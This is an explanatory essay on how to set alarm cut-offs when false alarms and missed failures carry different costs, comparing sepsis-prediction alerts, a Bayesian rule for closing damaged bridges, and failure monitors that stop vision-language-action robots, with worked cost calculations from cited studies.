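PhysioNet, an organization that shares medical data for research, held a competition in 2019 to predict sepsis in intensive care. Its organizers wanted a measure that took account of timing, as Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020) explain in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*. For every hour of a patient's stay, an algorithm had to predict either sepsis or no sepsis, and each prediction earned or lost points:

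- If the patient later developed sepsis, the reward for predicting it rose from 0 at 12 hours before onset to 1 at six hours before, then fell back to 0 at three hours after.
- Silence had no penalty until six hours before onset. The penalty then grew each hour, reaching 2 points at three hours after onset.
- A prediction of sepsis more than 12 hours early, or for a patient who never developed it, lost 0.05 points.
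- Silence about a patient who never developed sepsis scored 0.

The organizers added up the points and rescaled the total so that a perfect algorithm scored 1 and one that never predicted sepsis scored 0.

An algorithm that predicts sepsis at each of the ten hours from six hours before onset to three hours after earns 5 points. One that never predicts sepsis in those hours loses 10. That 15-point difference equals the penalty for 300 hours of false alarms. In the hour of onset, a missed prediction is about 33 times as bad as a false alarm, so by the single-decision rule an algorithm should predict sepsis even if the probability of it is only 3%.

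If a hospital sends an alert at the first crossing, such low cut-offs can produce many false alarms and very early ones. *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry, 2019) describes the algorithm that came sixth. At the cut-off that maximized its score, it flagged 45% of the patients without sepsis at some point. For the patients with sepsis whom it caught, the first alarm came a median of 27 hours before onset, long before the rewarded period began. The algorithm lost only 0.05 points for each early hour and could predict sepsis again later. In a hospital, staff might pay less attention to a later alert after receiving one so early.

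The winning algorithm scored 0.360 overall. *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (Reyna and Clifford, 2020) reports that it scored about 0.43 at each of the two hospital systems that had supplied training data, but −0.123 at a third that had not, which is worse than predicting nothing. The other four leading algorithms also had negative scores at the third system. Reyna and colleagues found that algorithms with a high AUROC at one system tended to have a high AUROC at the others, but the timing-based scores at the third system had almost no correlation with those at the first two. Unlike the AUROC, the timing-based score depends on a cut-off, so cut-offs that transferred poorly may explain part of the failure.

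### Holding back alerts

Hospitals can reduce alerts without changing the model by requiring the risk score to cross the alert threshold more than once, silencing alerts for a time after the first, or asking a person to check the patient before treatment starts.

*Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* reports far fewer false alarms when the system alerts only after several hourly threshold crossings within a set period (see the section on repeated checks). In the study's hospital data, 7.2% of patients had sepsis. Among 1,000 patients with that rate of sepsis, the rule would prevent about 160 false alarms but miss about four more cases, and precision would rise from 27% to 69%.

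The rule also delays every alarm it doesn't cancel. If it requires three hourly warnings, the alarm comes at least two hours after the first crossing. The median lead time in the study by Tuttle and colleagues was only two hours, so that delay would leave half of the correct alerts with no lead time. With scores every 15 minutes, three crossings can take as little as half an hour. But successive scores then use mostly the same measurements, so an error is more likely to persist and the extra crossings are weaker evidence.

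A hospital that uses silencing sends the first alert immediately and suppresses any others for a fixed time, often because someone has judged the first one false. A patient whose score stayed above the cut-off for a full day could set off 96 alerts at 15-minute intervals, but only three if each alert silenced the next eight hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated eight-hour silencing and found that it substantially reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low.

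Silencing can also suppress an alert that staff need. When Tuttle and colleagues added an eight-hour silence to their hourly evaluation, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. In the first two hours after arrival, 13.6% of predictions reached the cut-off, compared with 2–3% later. An alert in the first hour would silence the system until the ninth, but 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival. The harm depends on what staff do after the first alert, because they may not need another if they keep a close watch on the patient.

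Some hospitals add a second check between a sepsis alert and treatment. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes two children's emergency departments where an alert to a nurse prompts a short team meeting. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, asks a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. *Factors Driving Provider Adoption of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. The check therefore filtered out most of the alerts they evaluated, but clinicians still had to spend time on each of them.

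### Do earlier alerts help patients?

TREWS has also provided some of the best-known evidence that alerts can save lives. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, Multi-Site Study of Patient Outcomes after Implementation of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System for Sepsis*, followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed the 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before they received antibiotics. Adjusted for severity of illness, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

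This study compared quick responses to an alert with slow or missing ones, and every patient in the analysis had an alert. Clinicians may respond faster when sepsis is easy to recognize or the ward is quiet, and either could improve survival on its own. The adjustment can correct only for differences that the hospitals recorded. The analysis also leaves out patients without sepsis, so it does not measure any harm from false alarms.

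Weaker evidence supports the original Epic model. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. They point out that the study identified sepsis from billing codes and that greater awareness may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. Including milder cases would lower the death rate even if no patient did better.

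*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth. The trial compared usual care with usual care plus a sepsis warning shown to doctors and pharmacists. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it, and patients in the warning group spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks. The trial was small and took place at a single hospital. Because it compared warnings with no warnings, it doesn't show whether a hospital should send an alert when a score first crosses the threshold or wait for another score.

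## Closing a bridge on a cut-off that moves

A needless bridge closure can disrupt traffic for months, whereas a needless sepsis alert takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time. Li, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, propose an alarm rule that weighs this disruption against the danger of keeping the bridge open. At regular intervals, the manager either closes the bridge or keeps it open until the next decision. The bridge closes when its predicted risk of failure reaches a cut-off, which the program recalculates for each decision.

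### Closing now or deciding later

The manager can't see the damage directly. A crack may be growing inside a steel member while sensors record only the strain nearby. The manager therefore works with a belief *b*, a probability distribution over the possible states of the bridge, where a state includes quantities such as the depth of a crack and the stress that each load causes.

Let *W* be the cost of closing the bridge, *M* the loss if it fails while open, and *q* the probability that it fails before the next decision. With *V*(*b*) as the lowest expected cost, the recursion from the section on repeated checks becomes

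*V*(*b*) = min{*W*, *qM* + *γ*(1 − *q*)E[*V*(*b*′)]}.

The first term is the cost of a warning now. The second is the cost of staying open, which is the expected loss from a failure in the next interval, *qM*, plus the expected cost of deciding later, after new measurements have changed the belief to *b*′. The factor *γ* gives later costs less weight. The full version adds a small term for a bridge that fails while closed.

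Closing the bridge costs the same whether or not it would have failed, so the cut-off for a single decision is *W*/*M*.

### Simulating measurements before they exist

*V*(*b*′) depends on measurements that nobody has taken yet. Pre-posterior analysis deals with this by working out in advance what the manager would believe and do after each possible result. Engineers also use it to judge whether sensors are worth installing. *Value of information from vibration-based structural health monitoring* (2021), for example, uses the method to value long-term vibration measurements.

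Li and colleagues use pre-posterior analysis to choose the cut-off. At each decision, the program goes through these steps:

1. It updates its belief about the damage with the latest measurements.
2. It simulates many possible futures. In each one it generates new measurements, updates the belief as if they were real, recalculates the risk and draws at random whether the bridge fails.
3. For each candidate cut-off, it finds when the bridge would have closed in each future and averages the costs.
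4. It picks the cut-off with the lowest average cost.
5. It closes the bridge if the present risk has reached that cut-off. Otherwise the bridge stays open, and the program starts again at the next decision.

Suppose closing the bridge costs €4.3 million, a failure costs €22.1 million and the current risk is 5%. The program simulates 100 futures. In 90 of them, new data lower the risk to about 1%, and the bridge fails in one of these. In the other ten, the risk rises to 40%, and the bridge fails in four of these if it stays open. The comparison of candidates below ignores the lower weight on later costs.

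| Candidate cut-off | Closures | Failures | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 0 | €4.30 million |
| 40% | 10 | 1 | €0.65 million |
| Never close | 0 | 5 | €1.11 million |

The program chooses 40% and keeps the bridge open for now. One set of simulated futures is enough to compare every cut-off, because the cut-off affects only whether and when each future ends in closure. The program needs to test only the risk values that occur in the simulations, since a cut-off of 30%, for instance, would lead to the same closures as 40%.

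The simulation assumes that the chosen cut-off will stay constant, although the program will choose again later. Li and colleagues accept this simplification because searching for a series of future cut-offs would take much more computation.

### A cracked railway bridge in Sweden

The first case study concerns a railway drawbridge built between 1914 and 1916 over a canal in Vänersborg. *Dataset for damage detection retrieved from a monitored bridge* (Leander, Nyman and colleagues, 2023) provides sensor readings from 64 openings of the bridge. During one of them, late on 9 March 2023, a crack spread through part of a steel member near the counterweight. The monitoring service raised an alarm, and an emergency inspection found the crack.

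That service already used a simple form of deferral. According to SecurityWorldMarket's *AI upptäckte allvarlig skada på tågbro* (2023), it checked whether a change persisted before informing the bridge's manager. The Swedish transport administration then closed the bridge to trains. Riksdagen's *Stoppad trafik på Älvsborgsbanan*, a written question to a government minister, says the closure affected about 1,000 passengers a day. The planned reopening had slipped from April 2023 to the turn of 2024–25.

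Li and colleagues treat each opening as a decision point and estimate a separate risk from each strain sensor. Their damage model uses a standard formula for metal fatigue, in which every load deepens a crack slightly. The crack starts at an average depth of 1 mm, and the member fails when the crack reaches a critical depth, on average 15 mm.

The next table shows the costs calculated from the paper's inputs for this bridge and for the Chinese bridge in the second case study. The costs are based on a one-year closure of each bridge, and on ten deaths if the Swedish bridge fails and 100 if the Chinese one does.

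| Cost (€ million) | Swedish railway bridge | Chinese road bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding | 1.1 | 95.8 |
| Deaths | 16.7 | 167.0 |
| Detours and delays for a year | 4.3 | 467.6 |
| Closing the bridge, *W* | 4.3 | 467.6 |
| Failure while open, *M* | 22.1 | 730.4 |
| Single-decision cut-off, *W*/*M* | 19% | 64% |

When the crack spread at the 58th opening, the program responded by lowering the cut-offs for the two nearest sensors to about 0.062%. Even these lower cut-offs would not have closed the bridge until the 24th month, when the predicted risk would have reached them. The real manager did not wait that long. Li and colleagues attribute the program's delay to the limited damage and the assumed costs, and report that the program would issue a warning at once if a failure were much more expensive.

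### Stay cables in China

The second case study is a six-lane bridge whose deck hangs from steel cables. Wires broke in one cable, and inspectors found the damage in the sixth year of monitoring. The program decides once a month, using the predicted risk of failure over the next 12 months. It first warned about the damaged cable in month 53, when the risk exceeded the cut-off. For the cable next to it, which stayed undamaged, the program predicted no high risk for another 60 months.

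The warning came before the inspectors found the damage, but one correct alarm and one correct silence are weak evidence about recall or the false alarm rate. It is also unclear how much data the warning used. *Condition Assessment of Stay Cables through Enhanced Time Series Classification* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes a public dataset from this bridge that covers 14 of its 168 cables on ten days between 2006 and 2011. The dataset has no readings between May 2009 and November 2011. If the program had only these readings, its warning in month 53 relied on measurements more than a year old.

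The same dataset shows how a faulty sensor can resemble a broken cable. By the last day, the force recorded on one cable had dropped from about 2,300 kilonewtons to 69, because its sensor had failed.

### Why the cut-off moves

The cut-off applies to the predicted probability of failure over a set period, but the risk of waiting also depends on when in that period failure is likely. A 20% risk spread evenly over a year means a risk of about 1.8% in the next month, which leaves time for more measurements. If the whole 20% falls in the next month, waiting is much more dangerous.

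Shiryaev's machine needs only a constant cut-off because it is equally likely to go wrong at any age. A fatigue crack gets deeper with each load and grows faster as it deepens, so more of the predicted risk falls in the near future. In the Swedish case, the cut-offs fell as the damage appeared in the data.

The published cut-offs also moved for a less realistic reason. At each decision, Li and colleagues gave the program the real readings from the bridge's next five openings instead of simulating them, as the paper acknowledges. From the 53rd opening onwards, these included the opening in which the crack spread, so the program could start lowering the cut-off before any damage would have appeared in a live system's readings.

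### Comparing the fixed and re-optimized cut-offs

Li and colleagues compare their method with a fixed cut-off only for the Swedish bridge. If the program chooses the cut-off at the first opening and never changes it, the expected total cost is €3.31 million. With re-optimization it is €1.287 million, or 61% less. The fixed cut-off is too high for the damaged bridge. The predicted risk would take at least 50 months to reach it, so the alarm would come too late.

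Both figures are estimates from the paper's own damage and cost models. The fixed cut-off was also at a serious disadvantage because the program set it before there was any sign of damage. The comparison appears to use the expected costs calculated at the 58th opening, and the re-optimized cut-off is chosen to have the lowest expected cost at that point, so the fixed one could not have done better. A fairer test would simulate many bridges from the start, including those that never crack, and compare the average cost of the two rules.

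The low cut-offs are also hard to reconcile with the stated costs. At a risk of 0.062%, keeping the bridge open for one more interval adds at most €14,000 to the expected loss from failure. The model discounts costs by 10% per interval, so postponing a €4.3 million closure by one interval saves about €430,000, and by these numbers the manager should wait. Li and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, which is a reason to doubt the size of the reported saving.

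Re-optimization made much less difference in an earlier study. Bismut and Straub (2021), in *Optimal Adaptive Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Systems*, simulated a steel frame of the kind that supports an offshore wind turbine. The original plan scheduled an inspection every seven years, or sooner if the annual risk of failure exceeded 2%. After a first inspection found no damage, re-optimization raised the interval to nine years and the risk cut-off to 3%. In Vänersborg, by contrast, the cut-off fell after bad news.

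The expected cost over the rest of the frame's life fell from 16.9 to 15.9 times the cost of one inspection trip. This 6% saving is not much more than the 5% standard error that Bismut and Straub report for their original cost estimate. Most of the saving came from fewer inspections and repairs. Changing the risk cut-off alone had little effect on the cost of the original plan.

### Why re-optimizing should do no worse

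Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, re-optimizing the cut-off has an expected cost no higher than that of any fixed cut-off. Suppose 10% is the best constant cut-off for the rest of the bridge's life, given what the manager knows today. Today, the re-optimizing rule and the fixed rule then both use 10%. If the risk is above 10%, the manager closes the bridge under either rule, at the same cost. If it is below 10%, the manager keeps the bridge open under either rule, with the same risk until the next decision.

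The re-optimizing rule then selects a cut-off again. It can keep 10%, and it switches only if another cut-off has a lower expected cost given the new data. The proof starts with the last decision, where nothing is left to re-optimize, and applies this argument to each earlier decision in turn. Li and colleagues describe the proof as applying a standard result in dynamic programming. Bismut and Straub had used similar reasoning for a plan that changes once.

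The result holds on average, so a fixed cut-off can still do better on a particular bridge. It also doesn't show that a cut-off on predicted risk is the best kind of rule. The proof assumes a limited service life, bounded costs and the same set of candidate cut-offs at every decision. More importantly, it assumes the program calculates expected costs exactly and its models describe the real bridge correctly.

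The program estimates each cost from a limited number of simulations, so its estimates for some cut-offs will be too low by chance, and it is more likely to choose those cut-offs. More simulations reduce this error, but they can't correct a wrong model.

### Errors in the damage model and the costs

If real cracks grow faster than the model assumes, the program will underestimate the risk and close the bridge too late. Re-optimizing doesn't help, because every new calculation uses the same model. The Swedish crack, for example, spread suddenly during one opening. The program estimates the average stress from all past readings, so if each opening contributes equally, the 58th counts for less than 2% of the average. Li and colleagues warn that this averaging can slow the response to sudden damage, and that the program's uncertainty about its estimate shrinks with every reading, even an abnormal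 one.

Arcieri, Hoelzl and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging POMDPs and Bayesian decision making for robust maintenance planning*, measured how much a wrong model can add to maintenance costs. They used data from Swiss railway tracks to find a range of plausible models of how tracks deteriorate. They then optimized five maintenance policies, each for one of these models, and tested them in simulations that drew on the whole range. The five policies cost between 0.4% and 14% more than a policy optimized for all the models together. The worst did less well than packing down the ballast, the stones under the track, at every opportunity. However, a policy based on the average values of the models did slightly better than the one optimized for all of them.

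The cut-off depends directly on the assumed loss from a failure, so the program will close bridges too readily if it overestimates that loss and too late if it underestimates it. In the Swedish case, the ten assumed deaths make up three quarters of the loss. Assuming 20 deaths would lower the single-decision cut-off from 19% to 11%, and assuming none would raise it to 79%.

The model also treats the failure of one member or cable as the collapse of the whole bridge, with all the deaths and the full cost of rebuilding. A bridge may survive such a failure, in which case the model overstates the loss. But the model understates the cost of delay because it discounts later costs heavily. With monthly decisions, a loss one year away counts for only 28% of its value, whereas Bismut and Straub discount future costs by about 2% a year.

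The choice between closing the bridge for a year and leaving it open also omits a cheaper option, sending an inspector, as the real manager in Vänersborg did after the alarm. In the study by Bismut and Straub, an inspection trip costs 1 and a failure costs 3,000, so an inspection can be worthwhile at a risk far too low to justify closing a bridge.

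## Stopping a robot that may be failing

Stopping a robot arm is far less disruptive than closing a bridge, but the decision comes up much more often. Many new robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models often fail at unfamiliar tasks, so researchers build monitors that raise an alarm when a run seems to be going wrong.

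*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that computes a failure score from the model's internal activity. The cut-off changes over the run, and the designer sets it so that the score crosses it in at most a chosen share of successful runs, such as 5%. After an alarm, the robot aborts the task or a person takes over. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) keep the cut-off constant because a time-dependent one does not suit tasks of very different lengths.

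In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) asked whether acting on such alarms lowers the total cost of completing a task. They ran two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on a simulated robot arm with a limit of 220 steps per run. Of the 1,562 runs, 262 failed, all by running out of time. The main results come from 481 runs of each model on tasks with disturbances such as sensor noise.

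### Restarting from saved states

The method compares several responses to the same situation:

1. The robot attempts the task as usual, while a program saves the complete state of the simulator and the model every 8 or 10 steps.
2. The program later restarts the run several times from each saved state it tests. In some restarts the robot simply continues. In others it first performs a scripted recovery, in which it freezes, lowers and releases anything it is gripping, pulls back its arm and then resumes the task.
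3. Small random disturbances to the arm make the restarts differ. The share that succeed gives an estimate of the chance of success with that response.
4. The researchers calculate the cost of a third response, stopping and resetting, without simulating it.

They made 128,340 restarts in total.

### The last recoverable moment

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues call a state recoverable if at least one available response gives the robot a 50% or better chance of finishing in the remaining steps. They estimate this chance cautiously, so two successes in four restarts are not enough. The last recoverable moment is the latest saved state that meets this standard.

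OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of its 481 main runs. When the robot could only continue, 14 of the failed runs had a recoverable state, and the median last recoverable moment was step 44. The other 52 had none, so the robot was probably heading for failure from the start. When the scripted recovery was also available, 34 of the 66 had a recoverable state, and the median last recoverable moment was step 64.

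The last recoverable moment therefore depends on the response as well as on the robot's state. Attempting a recovery can also make things worse. In a separate set of OpenVLA-OFT runs with stronger random disturbances, 51 of 87 failures had a recoverable state if the robot continued, but only 41 did if it had to perform the recovery first. The recovery script uses 20 to 30 steps and can make the robot put down an object it was holding securely, which may explain the difference.

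An alarm can save the current attempt only if it comes while the robot can still recover. One monitor, steps-since-progress, counts how long the arm has gone without moving more than a centimetre between checks. On OpenVLA-OFT, its correct alarms came at step 133 on average and were usually much too late. But alarms at random times would also have come too late in about 73% of the failures that had a recoverable state, so late alarms alone do not show that a monitor is badly timed.

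Finding the last useful moment to stop a real robot takes repeated physical trials. Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, studied an arm that carries a box on a flat tray at full speed. For each movement that had dropped the box, they found the last moment at which a stop would keep it on the tray. They did this by replaying the movement and triggering the emergency stop at different times, halving the search interval after each attempt.

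### The break-even false alarm rate

If the response is to stop and reset, the robot abandons the current attempt whether or not it could still succeed. In these simulations, a failing run that nobody stops continues to step 220 and then needs a reset anyway. A correct alarm therefore saves only the time left before step 220, while a false alarm discards a run that would have succeeded.

Let *r* be the share of runs that fail, *S* the average saving per failure (zero if the monitor misses it), and *K* the cost of a false alarm. With a false alarm rate of *f*, the monitor saves *rS* per run on average and loses (1 − *r*)*fK*. The two are equal at the break-even false alarm rate,

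*f*\* = *rS* / ((1 − *r*)*K*).

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the cost of a reset at 1 and the price of time so that a typical successful run costs 0.1. For OpenVLA-OFT, such a run takes 97 steps, so each step costs about 0.00103. The inputs for steps-since-progress are then:

- **Failures:** 13.72% of runs fail, so *r*/(1 − *r*) is 0.159.
- **Saving:** The monitor catches 87.9% of failures and stops them 87 steps early on average. Each early stop saves 0.090, so *S* is 0.0788.
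- **False alarm:** The robot needs a reset, which costs 1, and a new attempt, which costs 0.297 on average, including any further failures and resets. The interrupted run would have taken another 54 steps, which saves 0.056. *K* is therefore 1.241.

The break-even rate is 0.159 × 0.0788/1.241, or 1.01%. The monitor's actual false alarm rate on new runs was 7.25%.

In 1,000 runs, the monitor would stop about 121 failures early, saving as much time as 10.8 resets take. It would also raise about 63 false alarms, and nine would be enough to cancel that saving. The net effect would be to add the equivalent of 0.0835 resets per completed task, a 28% increase over the 0.297 if nobody ever stops the robot. For the monitor to break even, about 93% of alarms would have to be right, but only 66% were. That 93% is also the single-decision cut-off for *F* = 1.241 and *M* = 0.090.

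| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Recall of steps-since-progress | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Average saving per failure, *S* | 0.079 | 0.042 |
| Cost of a false alarm, *K* | 1.241 | 1.196 |
| Break-even false alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |
| Break-even rate for a perfect, immediate detector | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |

The last row assumes a detector that recognizes every failure at the first step. For OpenVLA-OFT, it would save all 220 steps of each failing run, equivalent to 0.227 resets, but a false alarm could lose the equivalent of 1.297. Successful runs are also about six times as common as failures, so even a small false alarm rate would cancel the savings.

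More frequent failures raise the break-even false alarm rate, but only to a limited extent. In the strongly disturbed runs, where 58% of attempts failed, a detector that caught every failure would break even at a false alarm rate of about 10%. A false alarm does more harm in those runs because the replacement attempt will probably fail too.

### Why monitors passed detection tests and still added to the cost

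The researchers tuned the monitors to a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. In the main runs, that rate would be too high even for a detector that caught every failure. The actual rates on new runs were often higher, and one monitor modelled on SAFE averaged 26.5%.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then compared five monitors on up to four sets of runs, which gave 15 combinations, and applied five standard tests to each. Three tests used the AUROC, computed over the whole run or only its early part. Another used a score by Seligmann and colleagues that combines precision, recall and detection time, and the last measured how often alarms came before the last moment when recovery was possible. The monitors passed 61 of the 75 tests. But the researchers could not show for any of the 15 combinations that stopping the robot on an alarm led to smaller losses than never stopping it.

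None of the five tests accounts for what is lost in a reset. The time limit also makes some of them too easy. Every failure lasts 220 steps and most successes are much shorter, so a program that only counts steps can separate the two perfectly once the runs have ended. When the researchers restricted steps-since-progress to the early part of each run, its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

A clock that raises the alarm at a fixed step, without any information about the robot, passed 14 of 20 verdicts, one more than steps-since-progress. On OpenVLA-OFT, the clock stopped the robot at step 168 and added only 0.0038 resets per task, an increase that could be due to chance. By then, nearly all the runs that were going to succeed had finished, so there were few left to interrupt. The penalty for waiting is small in this model, because one more step of a failing run counts as only a thousandth of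 a reset.

The researchers also tried choosing each cut-off to minimize loss, measured in resets per task, instead of aiming for 5%. In five of eight cases, that cut-off produced no alarms on new runs. Alarms were more useful where failures were common. In the disturbed runs, the SAFE-style monitor reduced the loss in three of six evaluations, by up to 0.043 resets per task.

Software agents show a similar pattern. In *Continue or Restart?* (2026), coding agents solved more tasks when left alone than when a failure predictor decided which runs to restart. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that interventions did the most harm where agents usually succeed.

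### Cheaper responses to an alarm

False alarms matter less when the response to them carries a smaller penalty. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used the scripted recovery instead of a reset, the added penalty fell by a factor of 3 to 13, depending on the monitor. In the main runs, however, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening.

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had more success with replanning. Its simulated robot plans up to 50 steps at a time, and a monitor compares the camera images with what the planned movements should produce. After an alarm, the robot keeps moving while the model rewrites the rest of the plan. With a false alarm target of 5%, the share of successful runs rose from 61.4% to 68.9%, although the interventions spoiled 2.7% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Without alarms, failures were more common than in the main RESCUE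 runs, so there were more to prevent.

Liu and colleagues also compared a cut-off that changes over the run with a constant one. The changing cut-off caught 77.9% of failures in time, with a false alarm rate of 4.8%, while the constant one caught 71.5%, with a false alarm rate of 7.1%. But they calibrated the two cut-offs differently, which may explain part of the gap.

In the tray experiment, Shangguan and colleagues slow the robot arm gradually as the risk score rises, so they don't need a single alarm. In one example, the arm dropped the box when it moved at full speed, in a movement planned to take 1.2 seconds. With the speed control, it finished safely in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the beginning would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. Because a needless slowdown wastes so little time, the robot can respond even to weak evidence of failure.

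### Time limits, damage and real robots

The RESCUE results come from simulations built around ten basic tasks, with assumed penalties. When the researchers varied the time penalty for a typical successful run from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, the steps-since-progress monitor still increased the loss by between 0.087 and 0.055 resets per task.

Real robots can't return to a saved physical state, as *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) points out, so the restart experiments would be hard to repeat outside a simulator. An operator can calculate the break-even rate using only ordinary records of how long runs last, when alarms come and which runs fail, but must let some runs continue after an alarm to find out which alarms were false.

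The fixed time limit matters more, because every failure in the study occurs at step 220. The forecaster therefore knows when a failure would occur, and waiting carries no risk until the last step. Waiting is riskier with a robot that may drop a glass at step 60, because the next step could cause the whole loss.

The cost model also leaves out damage and injury. Including them would make early stops more valuable. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked 18,000 simulated runs for excessive force, displaced objects and similar hazards, and found violations in 58% of failed runs and 22% of successful ones. By the break-even formula, steps-since-progress would be worth using on OpenVLA-OFT, even with its 7.25% false alarm rate, if each correct alarm also prevented damage equivalent to about 0.55 resets.

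But Fan and colleagues also found that excessive forces typically lasted one to four control steps and came with little warning. An alarm at step 133 would often be too late, and waiting for stronger evidence would delay it further. Tilted or displaced objects usually stayed that way for dozens of steps, so a monitor would have more time to limit the consequences.

The value of a stop also depends on what the robot is carrying. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) multiply the probability that a failure harms a person or object by the severity of the harm, so hot coffee counts for more than iced water. An operator could then set a lower cut-off for a robot carrying hot coffee than for one carrying an empty cup. The predictions are still rough. For one of four simulated paths, the method predicted a harm score of 0.43, but the simulated average was 5.6.
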